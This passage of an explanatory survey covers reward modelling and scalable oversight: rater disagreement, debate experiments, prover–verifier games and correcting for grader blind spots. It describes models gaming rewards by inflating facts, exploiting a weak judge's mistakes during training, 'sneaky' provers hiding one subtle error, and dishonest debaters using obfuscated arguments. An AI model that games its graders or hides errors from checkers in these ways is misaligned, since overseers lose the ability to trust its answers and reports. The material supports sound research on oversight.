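| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
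| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and the number of facts increased both but made the answers worse. In an early experiment, a model that couldn't say much about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The paper defines the level of detail as the number of supported facts, but twenty general facts about immigration law add no detail about Wildes. Adding relevance to the reward largely fixed the problem until the researchers raised λ to 0.1. They used automated graders throughout, so people might rate the answers differently.

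*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several such rewards and found that they credited length, format or brevity instead of the factuality its benchmarks measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one of these biases can increase another, because a model that can no longer gain reward through length will learn to gain it in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment showed that rubric-based rewards have the same weakness. Developers therefore need to check a trained model's answers with graders and tests that were not used in the reward.

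### Keeping individual labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of keeping disagreements in the training data. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven language models to be less toxic. They handled conflicting ratings in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
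|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Using only the answers that raters fully agreed on may have done poorly because it left too little data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The number of labels can't fully explain the results, though, because averaging leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging may have worked because it preserves intermediate judgments that a majority vote discards. Toxicity also differs from level of detail, and a lower score doesn't show that the model served people with different preferences.

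Individual labels can also indicate how strongly people prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between raters, or the speed of a rater's choice, as a sign of strength. It compares these signals only within similar groups, such as choices by the same rater, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. These signals could mislead when answers contain false details. If every rater misses the error in C, their agreement looks like a strong preference, and so does the quick choice of a rater who skims both answers.

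### Giving each audience its own reward

For a model to decide which answer to give to whom, the reward has to depend on the reader *u* as well as the prompt and the answer. Keeping every label doesn't help with this decision. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier reward models that use personal preferences or added context, but note that the research behind them relied on simulated disagreements.

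If the lay and expert votes on ice answers A and B reflect what each group wants to read, separate rewards would favour A by 0.85 for lay readers and B by 1.39 for experts. Hiring more raters from either group would no longer change which answer each reward favours. This approach requires enough ratings for each audience and a way to identify or guess which audience the person asking belongs to.

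The same approach would be harmful for bridge answer C. Only 40% of lay raters chose A over C, so a reward trained on their votes would favour the false answer by 0.41 for lay readers. Lay readers didn't ask for a false figure, and most of these raters simply failed to notice it. Having an expert check the facts before readers choose, as with the ice question, gives a reward with separate terms for taste and error:

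$$r(x, y, u) = t_u(x, y) - k\, e(x, y)$$

Here *t<sub>u</sub>* is the reward for reader *u* when the facts are correct, *e* is the number of errors the checker finds, and *k* is the penalty for each error. Lay raters preferred bridge answer B to A by three to one, which gives a reward gap of 1.10. Without the penalty, C would get the same reward as B. With a perfect checker and *k* = 2.2, a false figure puts C's reward 1.10 below A's, so inventing a figure raises the expected reward only if the figure is at least about 50% likely to be right. If the checker finds only half of the false figures, the expected penalty falls to 1.10, and almost any guess again raises the expected reward.

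## Grading answers more detailed than the grader can check

Some answers contain details that no available expert or reference book can confirm. A known detail, such as the density of ice, can stand in for one of these if the grader has no way to look it up.

Answers B and C give the density of ice as 917 and 817 kg per cubic metre. This grader treats them as the same claim, and collecting more ratings won't separate them. If one rater in five notices that C's figure is false and the rest choose at random, B wins 60% of the comparisons, and a few hundred votes will reveal the difference. If nobody notices, B wins 50%, and more votes will only measure that 50% more precisely. Nothing in those votes would train a reward model to score B above C.

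### What the ratings leave unknown

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They mention an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but the viewers believed it was grasping the ball and gave it good ratings.

The theory describes behaviour by its features, the properties that the evaluator cares about. Three features are enough for the ice answers: saying that ice is less dense than water, describing the lattice, and containing a false figure. Let *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) be 1 if answer *x* has feature *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) be 1 if the grader believes it does. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the value the grader places on that feature, then

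$$\text{true score}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{rating}(x) = \sum_i b_i(x)\, w_i$$

The true score is the score the grader would give if they fully understood the answer. Suppose the grader's values for the three features are 5, 3 and −6.

| Answer | Features it has | Features the grader sees | Rating | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less dense | Less dense | 5 | 5 |
| B | Less dense, lattice | Less dense, lattice | 8 | 8 |
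| C | Less dense, lattice, false figure | Less dense, lattice | 8 | 2 |

The developer sees only the ratings and can infer the first two values from them, but nothing about the third, because the grader never believed that a figure was false. A value of −6 fits the ratings, but so does +6, which would make C the best answer. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code, so the ratings are compatible with a reward for security flaws.

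Their main result specifies what the ratings leave unknown, which they call the ambiguity:

$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

𝓔 converts the grader's values into ratings, and Λ converts the same values into true scores. 𝓥 is the set of values the developer considers possible. The kernel, ker 𝓔, contains every change to the values that leaves all the ratings the same. The ambiguity is the effect of these changes on the true scores. In the ice example, changing the value of a false figure changes C's true score but no rating.

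To give the grader something easier to judge, researchers have tried having models debate the answer and training a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Lang and Forré instead propose keeping the ratings unchanged and correcting for what the grader failed to see.

### Simplifying an answer can remove its error

Removing detail from an answer is the most obvious way to help the grader, but it can also remove the error. B and C both simplify to A, "Ice is less dense than liquid water." A grader who accepts A is correct but still doesn't know whether C is true.

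A more useful simplification keeps the difference between B and C. One example is the share of the floating ice that shows above the surface, which is 8% by B's figures and 18% by C's. Someone who doesn't know the density of ice may still remember that most of an ice cube sits underwater, and might find 18% too high.

Even then, a grader can use the coarser claim only to reject the precise answer, not to confirm it, because the coarser claim can be true when the precise answer is false. For example, a grader who correctly accepts "less than a tenth of the ice shows" can rule out 817 but not 920.

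The simpler claim also has to follow from the precise one, and popular explanations often don't follow from the precise ones. For example, B doesn't imply that "ice floats because water expands as it cools", though that sounds like a simple version of B. The sentence is misleading because liquid water contracts as it cools until it reaches about 4 °C. Rejecting it gives a grader no reason to reject B.

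### A debate about the density of ice

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing positions, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, because the opponent can keep asking about its flaw.

Suppose one model defends answer C and another criticises it, with a judge who doesn't know the density of ice. The debate might proceed as follows:

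1. The critic disputes only the figure of 817 and says that the correct one is 917. The judge can now ignore the lattice and the hydrogen bonds.
2. The judge can't choose between two unfamiliar numbers, so the critic works out what each implies. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram. Once frozen, it would fill 1.09 litres if the density of ice is 917, or 1.22 litres if it is 817. The judge can check this by division.
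3. The critic proposes a test. Water that fills a rigid, straight-sided container to a depth of 100 mm should rise to about 109 mm or 122 mm when it freezes. The defender must accept the test or explain what is wrong with it.
4. The judge freezes some water and measures the ice.

The debate started with the broad claim that C is a good explanation and moved to narrower claims until it reached one the judge could settle. If the ice is about 109 mm deep, C is false. But a measurement accurate only to within 2 mm is consistent with any density from about 900 to 935. The judge has refuted C and confirmed only a coarser version of B.

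The method works here because the judge can measure a consequence of the disputed number. Otherwise, the debate would end with two models confidently defending different numbers, and the judge couldn't tell which was right. A dishonest debater could also make what theorists call an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which every step looks plausible and nobody can find the faulty one.

Debate may also put too much weight on small errors. A critic who wins by finding any mistake could object that the density is 916.7, not 917. The judge would still need a rule for how much a mistake matters.

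### Debate with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 disputed COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim true or false, discussed it with AI advisers over three rounds, and judged it again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with access to reference sources. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

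*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, with ten pairs of true and false statements on each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Each human judge read one debate, and about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

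| Study | What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A single advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | A single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, judges improved after a debate but not after hearing a single advocate. This is a concern for ordinary grading, where the grader often reads only the model's own explanation of its answer. In the COVID-19 study, when a judge started with the right answer and the advocate argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. When the judge was wrong and the advocate was right, 75% of judges switched. Judges often followed the advocate in both cases, but more often when the advocate was right.

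More than half of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% could have come from guessing. Judges chose between two statements, so ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct at first and 53 after the debate, and the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The COVID-19 result is firmer because it draws on 448 debates and its judges started above chance.

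Carro and colleagues also found that confident judges were more often right. In a larger sample of judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident. A developer could keep those judgments and send the rest for further checking, but a quarter of the ones kept would still be wrong.

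The COVID-19 study also suggests that a correct general belief helps little with finer claims. One of its claims was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work can easily get this wrong. Before the debates, judges with mainstream beliefs were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. The researchers deliberately chose hard claims, so the gap might be wider on easier ones.

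A debate could correct a judge's general belief and so improve their verdicts on other details. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges about a different statement from the one debated. For example, a judge might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the change was not statistically significant. Because these judges did about as well as those asked about the debated statement, the researchers suggest that the benefit transfers. But that comparison is weak evidence, since its margin of error runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The study also tested transfer from one specific claim to another, not from a simplified answer to the precise answer behind it.

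### Debate with AI judges

Developers who need millions of ratings would prefer an AI judge, so Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
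| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges had already learned the facts, so the debates could add little and could lead them to abandon correct answers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about judges that can't tell 817 from 917 than about judges that have learned the figure but might be persuaded to reject it.

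Rahman and colleagues found better results for AI judges on the COVID-19 claims. Models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without such instructions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong, as it might when supplying rewards for training. Tests or hidden answers showed which labels were correct.

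The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The table shows how much this score improved when judges heard a critic as well as the solver. The last column shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of just summarising what they had read.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: solver only → with critic |
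|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, though a simpler prompt reduced the first to 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. These differences may plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish this firmly.

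A single critique was enough. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer who needs only a label could skip them.

The critics helped by being specific. A good critic might supply an input on which the program fails, or a square in the puzzle that the proposed rule gets wrong. The judge can check that one case without understanding the whole program, and a real failure proves that the program is wrong. If the critic finds no failure, the program may still contain one. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

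Most explanations have no equivalent of a failing input. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might break a vague judgment into smaller objections and "local claims" that a judge can evaluate more reliably, but they did not test this.

Developers also need to know whether the judge stays reliable while a model trains against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on mathematics with a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training and raised the model's peak accuracy. According to the paper, the critic can learn to exploit the judge instead if there are no limits on the model and critic. Answer B would then lose its reward because of a false objection to a correct figure.

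### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Prover–verifier training tries to make the original answer easier to check, without a debate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, developed a version for school mathematics problems with known answers. It repeats two stages:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict which solutions have the right final answer.
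2. Train a large model, the prover, in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In its sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Each round adds the latest solutions to the verifier's training data, so the verifier learns to catch tricks that fooled earlier versions. The goal is to train a prover whose correct solutions convince the verifier, and a verifier that no sneaky prover of the same kind can fool.

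Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to read. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. With prover–verifier training, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the checker used in training was only a small model.

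The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that they measured this in a pilot study with design flaws. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound but had one subtle error, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. The later solutions resemble ice answer C, which is right except for one digit.

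### Why readable solutions can be less accurate

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier result at about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for the other model.

The reward formula helps explain the loss. For each problem, the prover writes several solutions, and *V*′ is a solution's verifier score minus the average for that group. In the helpful role, the rewards are

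| Solution | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | *V*′ | −1 |
| Incorrect | −*V*′ | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing gets −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. The training therefore discourages methods that work but are hard to follow. The model also has to reason and explain in the same text. If it reaches the answer through steps that a weaker verifier can't follow, making the text easier to read can interfere with finding the answer.

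Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model to rewrite the first one's reasoning, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness, then left it unchanged. They trained a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. In this role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. As in the earlier method, they also trained it in a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers.

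| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translation barely reduced accuracy. However, the gap between 56.9% and 22.3% may exaggerate the advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score. The experiment also used small, old models.

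The translations became shorter and more structured as training went on, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, which was true of 99.8% of the translations they tested. A verdict on a translation's final answer therefore almost always applies to the solver's answer too. The same isn't true of the steps, because a translator could replace a bad step with a good one, or the reverse, and the translation would still count as faithful.

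Mistranslated details matter more for explanations than for arithmetic. If the question is "Does ice float?", a translator could change the density of ice from 917 to 817 kg/m³, keep the answer "yes" and pass the test. If the question is why ice floats, the density is part of the answer. A stricter test would have to compare each claim in the translation with the original, and somebody would need to decide which details the translator may leave out.

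School mathematics problems also contain all the facts needed to solve them. A translator could write that a litre of water freezes into 1.09 litres of ice and that dividing 1,000 by 1.09 gives about 917. A weak checker could follow the division but would still have to take the 1.09 on trust. Clearer reasoning helps the checker find errors in reasoning, but it doesn't supply missing facts.

### Correcting for what the grader missed

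Lang and Forré's approach uses other answers to work out how much the grader dislikes errors, then applies that to C, so the grader doesn't need to notice the error in C.

Suppose the developer adds answer D: "Ice floats because it is less dense than water. Its density is 1,200 kg per cubic metre." The grader knows that the density of water is 1,000, so the grader can tell that the figure is wrong. The statement that ice is less dense is worth 5 and the false figure −6, so D gets −1. The developer can infer the −6 by comparing D's rating with A's rating of 5.

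C has all the features of B plus a false figure, so its corrected score is 8 − 6 = 2. The same result comes from combining the ratings directly:

$$\text{true score}(C) = \text{rating}(B) + \text{rating}(D) - \text{rating}(A) = 8 + (-1) - 5 = 2$$

This is an instance of Lang and Forré's second main result. The ambiguity disappears if every answer's real features can be written as a weighted sum of the features the grader perceived in the rated answers. The grader must notice each kind of error at least sometimes, but can miss individual errors.

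Whether the correction is right depends on why C got an 8. If the grader missed the false figure, 2 is the right score. If the grader saw it and didn't think it mattered, the 8 was already right and the correction replaces the grader's judgment with the developer's. Showing the grader the error and asking again would distinguish the two cases, but only for errors the developer already knows about.

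The method also assumes that one value applies to all false figures. A grader might consider D's figure worse than C's because D's contradicts the rest of the answer. A −6 learned from D would then be too harsh for C. The developer could treat obvious and subtle errors as separate features, but the grader would then have to notice some of the subtle errors.

For answers beyond human expertise, the developer also needs a way to recognise the real features, and Lang and Forré propose using a very capable AI model's internal representations. To represent the grader's beliefs, they suggest asking the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. The developer doesn't have to reproduce the grader's exact concepts, as long as the model's representations can express them and the resulting belief model leaves no ambiguity.

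The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré call imitating human beliefs its most speculative part. A model can produce a falsehood while its internal representations still indicate the truth, so telling it to think like a person might change what it says but not those representations.

This approach avoids simplification, because the grader reads the precise answer and the developer calculates what the rating should have been. People decide how bad an error is, but the calculation relies on the AI to find the false figure. If the AI also gives the density of ice as 817, it will leave C's score at 8.

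### Does a less detailed answer help the judge?

No published study appears to vary only the level of detail shown to a judge. Several studies vary it, but each also changes something else.

- Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared bare answers with answers that came with a justification. This changes how much information the judge has and how much there is to read.
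- *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to check AI answers about science news articles, using the original document, three relevant passages or an AI explanation. These differ in source and length.
- *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ways of displaying a model's reasoning. People judged 73.5% of solutions correctly from plain text and 85.6% from an interactive graph, which shows that presentation can matter a great deal.

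More detail may not help a grader. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is small, but the extra detail wasn't much help to people who could already work out the problems themselves.

Using AI raters, the same researchers found that adding outside information, such as fact-check results or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem, helped expose errors in justifications, while rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't. This fits the ice example, where a grader who knows neither figure would find "about 917" as hard to check as "roughly nine-tenths as dense as water".

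A direct test could start with 100 precise answers, half of them with one false figure. Researchers would write two simpler versions of each, one that leaves out the figure, as A does, and one that replaces it with a rough consequence, such as how much of the ice shows above water. All versions would have similar lengths and the same format. Each judge would see only one version of an answer and say whether it was true. The researchers would score each verdict twice, once against the version shown and once against the original.

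The ice example suggests a prediction that no experiment has confirmed. When the figure is missing, judges could judge everything they read correctly and still be right about only half of the originals. Giving them a rough consequence would let them reject some of the false originals, provided they knew something about that consequence, such as how an ice cube sits in a glass.
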